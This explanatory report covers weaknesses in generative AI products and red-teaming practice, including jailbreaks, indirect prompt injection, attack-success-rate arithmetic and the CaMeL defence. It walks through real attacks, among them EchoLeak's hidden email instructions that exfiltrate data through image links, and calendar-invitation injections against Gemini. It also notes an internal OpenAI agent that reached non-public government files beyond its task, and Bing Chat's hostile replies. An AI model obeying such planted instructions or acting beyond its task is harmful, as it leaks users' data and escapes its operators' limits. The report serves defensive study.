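# Safety Vulnerabilities in Everyday Generative AI Products and the Rapid Growth of Red Teaming

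## Generative models in products and what red teaming means

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, audio or code in response to an input. Most people use these models through AI products such as chatbots, search pages, coding tools and email assistants, which combine a model with other software. Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as adversaries or ordinary users to find out where such a product fails. It began in American military planning decades before generative AI, and computer security specialists adopted it long before anyone applied it to chatbots.

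A large share of the public now uses these products. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, and more than 100 million people paid for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Estimates of business use depend heavily on the survey question. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of a fortnightly Census Bureau survey, puts the share of US employer businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks at 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. Until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues,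 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms, found that 69% of firms used AI.

### What the model does and what the software adds

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) uses an email assistant like the clerk's to explain how Microsoft's AI Red Team, which wrote the paper, analyses attacks.

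The model only takes in text and generates a continuation, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Its training makes continuations that answer a request more likely. The software around it supplies the mailbox, the password and access to this morning's messages.

Suppose the clerk asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The software starts with the developer instructions, in which the company that built the product tells the model its job, such as to summarise messages briefly and stick to office business. In the next step, called retrieval, the software searches the mailbox and copies the messages that seem relevant, perhaps a dozen. It then joins the developer instructions, the clerk's request and the emails into one text and passes that to the model. The context window is the text a model reads at one time, and here it contains words from at least three kinds of author: the developer,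 the clerk and whoever wrote to her.

A simple assistant just shows the summary on the screen. Many products also give the model tools, which are functions for tasks such as opening an attachment, checking a calendar or sending a reply. When the model's output includes a request for a function, the software runs it, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps.

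The developer or the clerk's employer can use permissions to limit what the assistant does. They can let it read the inbox but not the archive, or draft replies but send them only after the clerk presses a button. Permissions in consumer products can already be broad. Mediasat reports that OpenAI's agents, called dots, can connect to a user's email and calendar, flag changes there without being asked, and sign in to websites if the user allows it. They can also pay for purchases, but the user has to confirm every payment.

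The same model can therefore be fairly harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a language model that helps with creative writing to the same model summarising patient records, where a mistake does far more harm. Likewise, the email assistant can at worst mislead the clerk if it can only read and summarise, but if it can also send mail, it can pass her employer's invoices to a stranger.

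### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and plain accidents

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a system cause harm or break its rules, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, if the assistant confuses two suppliers' messages and gives the clerk the wrong bank account for a payment, the money goes to the wrong place even though nobody attacked the system.

Developers try to prevent harmful output and actions by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and setting permission rules like those described above. These safeguards can also misfire. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 129 papers on attacks and defences, calls it "overkill" when a model refuses a harmless question because it contains an alarming word. For example, an assistant might refuse to summarise a note from the IT department about killing a stuck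 process.

A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a model to produce something its safeguards should block. Suppose the clerk wants a threatening letter to a colleague. The assistant refuses when she asks outright, so she rewords the request, perhaps as a scene in a play, until it complies. She wrote the input herself and got what she wanted. The letter puts the colleague at risk and, in a different way, the company that promised its product would not do this.

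Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in place of its assigned task. The name dates from 2022 and borrows from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the product. For example, a user of the email assistant might enter text that makes it print the developer's confidential instructions instead of the summary. The output need not be dangerous or abusive, so this is not a jailbreak in the strict sense, although one input can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak.

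Indirect prompt injection places an attacker's instructions in material that the model reads for someone else. In the example Bullwinkel and colleagues work through, a scammer sends the clerk an email containing a hidden instruction. When she asks for her usual summary, the software retrieves the scammer's message along with the others. Models often fail to distinguish instructions from data, so the model follows the instruction and puts a malicious link in the summary. If the clerk clicks the link, it might steal data from her computer or install malware on it. She does nothing unusual, and the scammer needs only her email address, not access to her assistant.

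Lin and colleagues similarly define jailbreaking as bypassing a model's safety measures and prompt injection as hijacking its intended task. Their examples of injection include producing false summaries and sending sensitive information to a malicious address, either of which an email assistant could do. Terminology varies, however, and Microsoft's team calls indirect injection a "cross-prompt injection attack". For the email assistant, it usually helps to ask who wrote the offending text and who is harmed by it. A clerk who writes it to get around the rules is misusing the product, but if a stranger writes it and the clerk is harmed, she is the victim of an attack carried out through her own software.

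These failures also lead to different kinds of harm. Security harms, such as stolen or altered data and leaked passwords, are similar to those computer security has dealt with for decades. Content harms come from what the model produces, such as hate speech, encouragement of violence or self-harm, child abuse material, and help with crimes. The invoices mailed to a stranger are a security harm, and the threatening letter is a content harm. Microsoft's team tests for both, and some of its cases fall between the two. In one operation, the testers jailbroke a language model and connected it to speech software so that it could talk a person into a scam. The model produced only persuasive speech, but a victim of such a call could lose money or have their identity stolen.

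### From Cold War exercises to chatbots

The term red teaming originated in the United States in the early 1960s. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, also assembled a red team and a blue team to explore which contractor should get the contract for an experimental aircraft. The term therefore covered organised disagreement as well as mock combat from early on, and its meaning has remained flexible.

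Red teaming took on a more definite meaning in computer security, where a red team attacks an organisation's networks with the organisation's permission and reports back, while a blue team defends them, usually without advance warning. Microsoft brought the practice to AI relatively early, setting up its AI Red Team in 2018. The team first looked for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models such as classifiers. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the launch of Bing Chat in February 2023 as the start of a period in which products connected language models to tools, databases and outside sources. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products and had expanded its work from security to include content harms.

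Security specialists distinguish red teaming from penetration testing. In a penetration test, the organisation knows that testers are trying to break into its computer systems and is ready to defend them. A red team attacks without warning, and it may also deceive employees or try to get into the building. Much of this is absent when a company tests its own model. Lin and colleagues describe red teaming in AI as "a controlled process typically conducted by model developers", which leaves little room for surprise. But the testers still try to think like a particular opponent.

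A conventional penetration tester would look at the email assistant's login page, server and connection to the mail database. Microsoft's team instead recommends starting with the worst possible harm, such as private mail reaching an outsider. The testers then work backwards to what could cause it, for example a hostile message, an overly broad permission or an ordinary bug in the code. One real operation combined several prompt injections with a product's ability to run code to extract private user data. Tests of the model alone could easily have missed this, since part of the weakness lay in what the rest of the system allowed the model's output to do.

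Unlike red teaming, a benchmark uses a fixed set of test items, scored the same way for every system. Two email assistants can therefore be compared on the same 500 hostile messages, and so can later versions. But someone has to think of those messages beforehand. Benchmarks measure existing notions of harm, as Bullwinkel and colleagues argue, whereas a red team can explore what a new capability might do and then write new test items for it. A red teamer can also change approach after each response. However, two red teams may investigate different things and produce findings that can't be compared.

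Part of this work is now done through automated red teaming, in which a program, often another model, generates and refines the attacks. Microsoft built a tool for this called PyRIT after it had more products than its staff could test by hand. Lin and colleagues treat automated methods as a search through the enormous space of possible inputs. They find that these methods scale easily but often produce attacks with little variety, and suggest combining them with strategies that people have discovered by trial and error.

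Definitions of red teaming differ on whether accidental failures count. Lin and colleagues define it as simulating malicious scenarios, while Microsoft's framework explicitly includes testers who play harmless users and run into failures unintentionally. The payment that went to the wrong supplier involved no attacker, so it counts as a red teaming finding only under the broader definition. Critics complain about this looseness, which also makes companies' reports harder to compare, because a count of "vulnerabilities found through red teaming" may include everyday errors at one company and exclude them at another.

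### Attack success rate

Testers usually report their results as an attack success rate. Lin and colleagues give the standard formula:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_i I(Q_i)}{|D|}$$

Here $D$ is the set of test queries, $|D|$ is the number of queries, and $Q_i$ is one of them. The function $I$ equals 1 if the model's output complies with the attack and 0 if it does not. The formula divides the number of successful attacks by the number of queries.

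Both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction depend on a choice. For the numerator, researchers must decide what counts as compliance. Some studies look for stock phrases of refusal such as "I am sorry", and others ask a language model to judge the reply. The phrase method can count a useless or garbled answer as a success because it contains no apology. Security harms often allow a firmer check, such as whether the invoice left the mailbox, but whether a letter is threatening enough to count is a matter of judgement.

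The result can change a great deal depending on what counts as one trial. Suppose testers test the email assistant with ten scenarios, each with a different attacker goal, such as inserting a malicious link in the summary, forwarding an invoice or deleting a message. They try each scenario 20 times, for 200 attempts in total. One scenario succeeds 12 times, three succeed twice each, and the other six never succeed, which makes 18 successes.

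| Unit of trial | Successes | Trials | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 18 | 200 | 9% |
| Scenario, if at least one attempt works | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Scenario, if more than half the attempts work | 1 | 10 | 10% |

All three figures describe the same afternoon's work. A vendor could truthfully advertise 9% and a critic could truthfully object that it was 40%.

The second row also depends on how many attempts the testers make. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts on average has about an 18% chance of showing up in 20 attempts and about an 87% chance in 200. A rate counted by scenario therefore means little unless the testers also report how many attempts they allowed, because the assistant can look worse simply because somebody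 tested it longer.

The right denominator depends on the risk being assessed. An employer who wants to know how likely one hostile email is to succeed should look at the rate per attempt. Whether the attack ever works matters more when a scammer can send the same email to thousands of people for almost nothing. Neither rate gives the chance that the clerk will lose an invoice this year, because that also depends on how often attackers try.

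## Why building a model into a product creates new weaknesses

The email assistant can send the clerk's invoices to a stranger even when all its code works as the programmers intended. This is partly because of how models read text and how developers train them, and partly because of what the product lets the model do and how many people and messages it handles.

### Instructions and data in one stream

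Prompt injection is so similar to SQL injection that many web developers expect the same fix to work. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose the clerk's company runs a web page where suppliers type their name to see their unpaid bills, and a careless programmer has written the page to insert whatever a supplier types into the middle of a database command. A supplier who types SQL instead of a name can then change the command and see everyone's bills.

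Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the supplier's text, then sends the text separately. Because the database handles commands and values differently, it looks the text up as a name, whatever the text contains.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because a language model does not distinguish instructions from data. It continues whatever text it receives, and that text includes the developer's instructions, the clerk's request and the scammer's email. Developers can put markers around the emails, train the model to give the developer's instructions priority, or scan incoming mail for suspicious wording. David C thinks some of these measures make attacks harder,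 but they all try to add a distinction that the model itself lacks, and he sees a good chance that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", an older security term for a program with special access that an outsider tricks into using that access for him. In the clerk's case, the scammer uses her assistant to reach a mailbox he can't open himself. Programmers can fix this flaw in conventional software, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". He advises companies to assume that some risk will remain, to limit the damage in advance, and to reconsider using a model at all where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

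The premise describes how current models work and is hard to dispute. The forecast is less certain, because it assumes that future models will also take in instructions and data as a single text. The argument also doesn't establish how often a model will confuse the two, since everything David C says about the missing boundary would be true whether the confusion happened in half of all attempts or in one out of ten thousand.

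### What safety training leaves open

The clerk's threatening letter needs another explanation, because she is the user and the assistant should follow her instructions. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to how developers train models. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. The paper proposes two ways that refusal training can fail.

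Wei and colleagues call one of these "competing objectives." Training discourages the model from refusing harmless instructions, so a user can pair a harmful request with a harmless-looking condition that a refusal would violate. Once the model has begun to comply, its earliest training also makes it more likely to continue than to refuse abruptly. To check that the conditions mattered, they put 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Two attacks of this kind each worked on roughly a quarter of the requests. Replacing the condition in one attack with a neutral greeting cut its success rate to 6%, and reversing the condition in the other cut it to zero.

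The second failure, mismatched generalization, occurs because the original training text is far more varied than the safety training. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in a rare language or an odd format without having learned to refuse it. This can give a more capable model a weakness that a less capable one lacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't make sense of requests written in a common text encoding. GPT-4, the stronger model, could, and it answered about a third of the harmful requests in that form, although it refused nearly all of them in plain English.

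Wei and colleagues argue that bigger models and more data won't solve the problem alone. The training method behind GPT-4's predecessor InstructGPT penalised the model for drifting too far from its original version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text, so safety had to compete with other aims whatever the model's size. Safety training must also cover each new skill a model gains. The researchers conclude that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. An email assistant that pairs an advanced model with a simple filter doesn't meet this standard, because the filter may let through a message that only the model can read.

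Lin and colleagues build on this analysis and sort attacks by the capability they exploit:

- **Text completion.** The tendency to continue a familiar pattern comes from the first stage of training and persists underneath everything that comes later.
- **Instruction following.** A model that can play roles and obey detailed constraints on style or format may attend to these and miss the harmful purpose.
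- **Generalization.** The model carries its knowledge into languages and codes for which developers have little safety data.
- **Being modifiable.** Someone with access to the model's internal parameters or settings can change them, for instance by retraining the model on examples that wear away its refusals.

A scammer who can only send email can't use the last of these, but a company that adapts a model for its own office could weaken the safeguards by accident. The other three are much of what makes a model useful in an email assistant, so developers can't simply remove them. Trying to cover the gaps can also make a model less useful. One team that Lin and colleagues cite gave a model extra safety training in several languages, which lowered its rate of unsafe answers from 0.8 to 0.6 but also lowered its usefulness score from 0.45 to 0.35.

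Wei and colleagues describe their confirmation of the two failure modes as indirect because they couldn't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success without scoring its accuracy. The models they tested are long out of date, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine several techniques. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious, calling the account a "prominent hypothesis" and the reasons for such failures insufficiently understood. The account covers only failed refusals, so it doesn't explain why an assistant confuses two suppliers' bank details.

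### Three conditions for stealing data

A model that follows a hostile instruction does little harm if it can't access or send anything. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, names three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. His account applies to any model because it concerns what the product connects to the model.

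The email assistant has all three if it can read the clerk's mailbox, summarise messages from strangers and send mail. A hidden instruction in the scammer's message enters the context window. The model follows it and requests a search for invoices, which the software runs. The model then requests an email to the scammer with the invoices attached, and the software sends it.

The company could keep private data from the assistant by giving it a separate inbox for public enquiries and no access to the clerk's. The scammer's message would still arrive and might still hijack the model, which could reply to him but would have no invoices to send.

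If the company takes away the untrusted content instead, the assistant reads only files that the clerk wrote herself. It can still access the invoices and send mail, but the scammer cannot get instructions to the model. This restriction is awkward for an email product, which exists largely to handle messages from other people. Limiting the assistant to mail from colleagues would help less than it seems to, because a colleague might forward the scammer's message.

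The company can also stop the assistant from sending data out. The assistant still reads everything, and a hidden instruction may even make it copy an invoice into the summary, but the summary stays on the clerk's screen. Besides removing the send function, the software has to block other outgoing routes. Willison points out that any web request can carry data, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. He says vendors who learned of such flaws in their products usually fixed them by blocking the outgoing route.

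That helps less when users connect tools from different suppliers themselves. Willison is particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, because it encourages people to mix tools freely, with no single vendor overseeing the combination. David C passes on a rule for designers from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The scammer has no right to search the clerk's mailbox, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search it while reading his message.

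Willison's account covers only data theft. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides text in his CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve him for interview. No private data leaves the company, but the recruiter may interview an unsuitable candidate and pass over a better one. An assistant that can delete messages or make payments can also do damage, even if it has no way to send data out. Willison's three conditions make theft possible, but whether an attacker can exploit them "easily", as he writes, depends on the model and on how many attempts the attacker gets.

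### Rare failures and many attempts

Suppose a hostile email has a 1% chance of hijacking the assistant, and the scammer sends 100 of them. If the attempts are independent, the formula for repeated attempts, with $p=0.01$ and $k=100$, gives the chance of at least one success:

$$1-(1-p)^k = 1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

If an attack fails 99 times out of 100, a scammer who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 300 emails, the chance is about 95%. A defence that cuts the success rate per email to 0.1% lowers the chance for 100 emails to about 10%, but the scammer can get back to 63% by sending 1,000. This is why Willison distrusts products that claim to detect "95% of attacks", which he calls a failing grade in web security. Such a filter lets through one hostile email in twenty, so it offers little protection when sending twenty emails is free.

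Even without an attacker, rare errors add up over many requests. If an assistant handles 100 million requests a day and mixes up two suppliers in one out of a million, about 100 payments a day go to the wrong account. That average holds even if the errors are related, but the 63% figure holds only if attempts are independent, which real attempts rarely are.

The chance of success differs from task to task. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a benchmark's standard attack against an undefended agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It succeeded in one of 389 cases (0.3%), but repeating the same text might never work in the other 388. As an extreme example, suppose an attack always works on one kind of request in a hundred and never on the rest. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 identical emails to a clerk who makes only one kind of request have a 1% chance of succeeding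 at least once, not the 63% the formula gives. Whenever $p$ varies between targets and stays fixed for each, putting the average $p$ into the formula overstates the average risk from repeated attempts on the same target. Attacks spread across many clerks are different because they are more likely to reach a vulnerable one.

Treating attempts as independent also ignores learning, which can raise or lower an attacker's chance of success. Ma and colleagues used a program that rewrote the hostile text over six rounds, knowing only how many cases each version had succeeded in, and it got past many defences that had stopped the fixed attack. Variety helps attackers even without learning. In the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, no single attack worked on all 32 harmful requests, but at least one of 28 attacks worked on each request. Defenders can learn too. David C recommends logging failed tool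 calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, and a company that notices the early failures can block the sender before further attempts.

### The objection that these are ordinary software flaws

A sceptic might say that none of these weaknesses is new. The assistant was allowed to send mail to anyone without a person confirming the message, and the software loaded images from unknown addresses. Security specialists have criticised such design choices for decades and know how to correct them. Confusing instructions with data is also a familiar problem, which David C names as the shared cause of SQL injection and several other well-known flaws in websites and programs.

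The objection is largely right about the remedies, since most of the reliable ones are permissions and other conventional controls, but it is less convincing about the cause. After a programmer closes the route through which one attack sent its data, the model will still follow the next hostile instruction, because that behavior doesn't come from a faulty line of code that can be corrected. A new tool may also open another route. Mail programs have long combined private messages, strangers' messages and a send button without this particular danger, because a sentence in an email doesn't operate an ordinary mail program. Adding a model makes the combination risky because the model can follow instructions in a stranger's email.

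An AI assistant still has a login page, a server and a database connection, and any of them can have an ordinary bug. Lin and colleagues write that generative models introduce more vulnerabilities than conventional systems because they are so versatile. They give no count to support this, and one would be hard to produce. Even without a count, the model adds a kind of weakness that the product wouldn't otherwise have.

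Calling a flaw ordinary is not very reassuring. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after the technique was first described, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults became common only after years of breaches, and he fears that companies now adding models to most of their applications will repeat the pattern.

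### CaMeL: limiting what a hijacked model can do

Designers can accept that hostile text will sometimes fool a model and restrict what can happen next. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, takes this approach. Its system, CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), uses two models and a conventional program that supervises both.

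Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to find the new accountant's address in this morning's email and send her the March invoice. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the system handles a request of this kind:

1. A planning model sees the clerk's request but none of her emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: fetch the email, extract an address from it, send the invoice to that address.
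2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line. For the second step it passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must return an email address and nothing else.
3. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planning model and attaches tags to it. These record where a value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) sets out. An address taken from an email inherits the email's status as untrusted.
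4. Before any tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. The policy might allow mail to known colleagues and require the clerk's approval for anyone else.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward every invoice to the scammer. Only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything. The program has no step for forwarding every invoice, and the planning model never sees the instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

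A subtler message might trick the quarantined model into returning the scammer's address instead of the accountant's. The plan would stay the same, but the invoice would go to the scammer. This attack would have defeated the two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. CaMeL's tags are meant to prevent it by letting the interpreter identify an unfamiliar address as coming from an untrusted email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which restricts a program's access to the rest of the computer. A sandbox that allows outgoing mail will also allow a plausible email containing stolen data.

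CaMeL can't guarantee that a summary is true, since the quarantined model may repeat false claims from a hostile message. It also doesn't prevent the threatening letter, because CaMeL trusts the clerk's own request and a jailbreak in that request goes straight to the planning model.

The protection requires somebody to write the policies and keep them up to date, and a clerk who must approve every unfamiliar address may soon approve them all without checking. CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which compared several defences, attributes this to the time spent writing the program, correcting it after errors and calling the second model.

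The largest drawback may be that the assistant completes fewer tasks. The original tests suggested that this loss was fairly modest, but Ma and colleagues found a much larger one when they compared ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest loss of ordinary tasks on four of the five models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent completed 70.2% of tasks without a defence and 40.4% with CaMeL. Most of that drop came from tasks set in the office messaging program Slack, where completion fell from 95.2% to 23.8%, while completion of travel booking tasks didn't change.

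The tasks themselves probably explain part of the difference. Several of the Slack tasks depend on what a message or web page contains, and two ask the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. A planner that isn't allowed to read the list can't write the program in advance. For the email assistant, this would rule out requests that a busy clerk would want to delegate, such as "deal with whatever the accountant wants".

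More capable models may reduce this drawback, but products that use several agents have another weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A hostile instruction in a database reached the first two agents as untrusted data and didn't change their plans. The coordinating agent then included the text in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

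Their remedy passes trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with their remedy. The agents also completed fewer tasks with the remedy, though the drop was modest with the strongest of the five models they tried.

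## Documented failures in products on the market

Customers, security researchers and bereaved families have all revealed failures in AI products, and in one case a company found the failure in its own records. The table groups some of the best-documented cases by kind of vulnerability.

| Kind of vulnerability | Product | Who found it | Damage shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Air Canada's website chatbot, 2022 | A customer | C$650.88 in damages |
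| Leaked data | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Security researchers | None known |
| Hijacking by outside content | Google's Gemini, 2025 | Security researchers | None beyond demonstrations |
| Harmful output | Grok, 2025–26 | Users and the people pictured | Sexualised images of real people in public view |
| Harmful output | ChatGPT, 2026 | A user's family | A death whose cause is in dispute |
| Safeguards that weaken over long use | Bing Chat, 2023 | Early users | Hostile replies |
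| Safeguards that weaken over long use | ChatGPT, 2025 | A user's family | A death for which OpenAI denies responsibility |
| Actions beyond the assigned task | An internal OpenAI agent, 2026 | OpenAI | Access to non-public government files |

These kinds of failure overlap. For instance, outside content hijacked Copilot, causing it to leak data. The OpenAI agent was never on sale, but it is included because it harmed a real organisation outside the company.

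### Wrong answers from Bing Chat and Air Canada

In February 2023, Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on an OpenAI model, to early users, who found faults within days. Fortune (2023) reported that it wrote about future events in the past tense, failed basic questions about the current year and got financial calculations wrong. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* describes a reply that credited the American football player Patrick Mahomes with both one Super Bowl win and two. He had won his second the night before, so the chatbot had probably mixed old web pages with new ones.

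Some replies were also hostile. In *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI*, Newman quotes a user's report of a reply that accused the user of deceit and added, "I have been a good Bing." In a blog post that month, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft linked such replies to sessions of 15 or more questions, which it said could confuse the model about what it was answering. Microsoft also admitted that it hadn't fully foreseen people using a search product for "social entertainment".

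The company soon limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, as OnMSFT's *Major quality improvement coming to the new Bing this week* (2023) reported. It also planned to give the model four times as much search data to base its answers on. None of these reports describes a user who lost money or came to harm. Chatbots now allow very long conversations again, and the same weakness has reappeared in much more serious circumstances.

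Customers can lose money by acting on a chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the reply, customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets to Toronto and back, applied for a partial refund within a week and kept writing to the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

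In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy through its chatbot. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

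The Air Canada ruling is the firmest finding in the table, because a tribunal weighed the evidence from both sides, but it is weaker evidence about generative models. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have returned a sentence that an employee had written. Rivers held Air Canada liable for the wrong answer, and his reasoning would apply equally to a chatbot that composes its own answers, because he thought it made no difference whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

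### From an incoming email to leaked data

Microsoft 365 Copilot puts a model inside Outlook, Teams and other office programs, where it can read the mail and files the employee can open. Much like the clerk's email assistant, it reads private data and strangers' messages, so it meets two of Willison's three conditions for data theft, and an attacker needs only a way to send the data out.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that a researcher reported to Microsoft in February 2024. A phishing email carried instructions that made Copilot search the user's inbox and add what it found to a link in invisible characters. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

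EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft's Copilot, let an attacker steal data without the victim clicking anything. Aim built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence, and Copilot's filter for hostile instructions lets it through. The attack takes effect when the employee asks Copilot about something at work and the software retrieves the email along with internal material. The model then follows the attacker's instructions and copies sensitive details from its context window into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loads images automatically, so displaying the answer sends the details out.

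Microsoft had two more safeguards in place. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some ways of writing them. The other blocked images from unapproved addresses, but the researchers got past it by sending the request through an approved Microsoft service. Both safeguards and the email filter stopped the obvious version of the attack, so Aim's work consisted largely of finding a less obvious way past each one.

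Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The advisory followed on 11 June under the number CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's identifier in a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

There is no evidence that EchoLeak harmed any customer, but this does not quite prove that it harmed nobody, because a victim would have had almost nothing to report. An employee would have seen at most a broken image, and the demonstration email also instructed Copilot not to mention the message. Microsoft runs the service and was in a better position than its customers to look for signs of an attack.

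Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both ratings describe an attack over the internet that requires no account and nothing from the victim beyond normal use of Copilot. These base scores rate what an attack could do and how easily, regardless of how often the flaw has been exploited.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". That is fair if a researcher's demonstration counts, although the 2024 flaw needed only one click to do the same. Their account of the repairs is more useful to someone choosing an email assistant. Microsoft began removing certain links and images from outside messages before Copilot reads them, and reportedly let customers stop Copilot from reading outside mail in some settings.

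Researchers at Radware, another security company, reported a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, to OpenAI in June 2025. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and can read a user's Gmail account. Hidden text in an email could make Deep Research search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. Unlike in EchoLeak, where the employee's own program made the outgoing request, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the employer's monitoring might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also treats ShadowLeak as a research finding, not as evidence of real victims.

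### A calendar invitation that starts a video call

Strangers can put text in front of an assistant through calendar invitations as well as email. Google's Gemini can read a user's calendar, including invitations sent by other people. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes an attack that placed instructions in the titles of invitations. When the user asked about the day's meetings, Gemini's calendar tool fetched the titles, which brought the instructions into the context window.

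In one demonstration, the instructions made Gemini wait until the user typed a word of thanks and then open a link to a Zoom meeting. The phone joined the call and streamed video of the user, so *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) classifies the attack as spyware. The delay helped disguise the cause, because the call began after a harmless message from the user rather than when Gemini read the calendar.

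The attack could open an app automatically only on Android phones, and only if the operating system's permissions allowed it. The user also had to ask about the calendar, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* notes that even then the attack could fail. The researchers reported their attacks to Google, which introduced additional safeguards. They didn't produce evidence that anyone outside the research had received a malicious invitation.

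This case shows that attackers can go beyond stealing text, as in EchoLeak, and take control of a device. It also shows that filtering email alone can't protect an assistant, because any field an outsider can fill in, even a meeting title, may end up in the context window.

### Harmful output without an outside attacker

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers requests publicly on the social network X. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users asked it to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing. Grok produced many such images and posted them in its replies. Many users got these images with plain requests, without a jailbreak.

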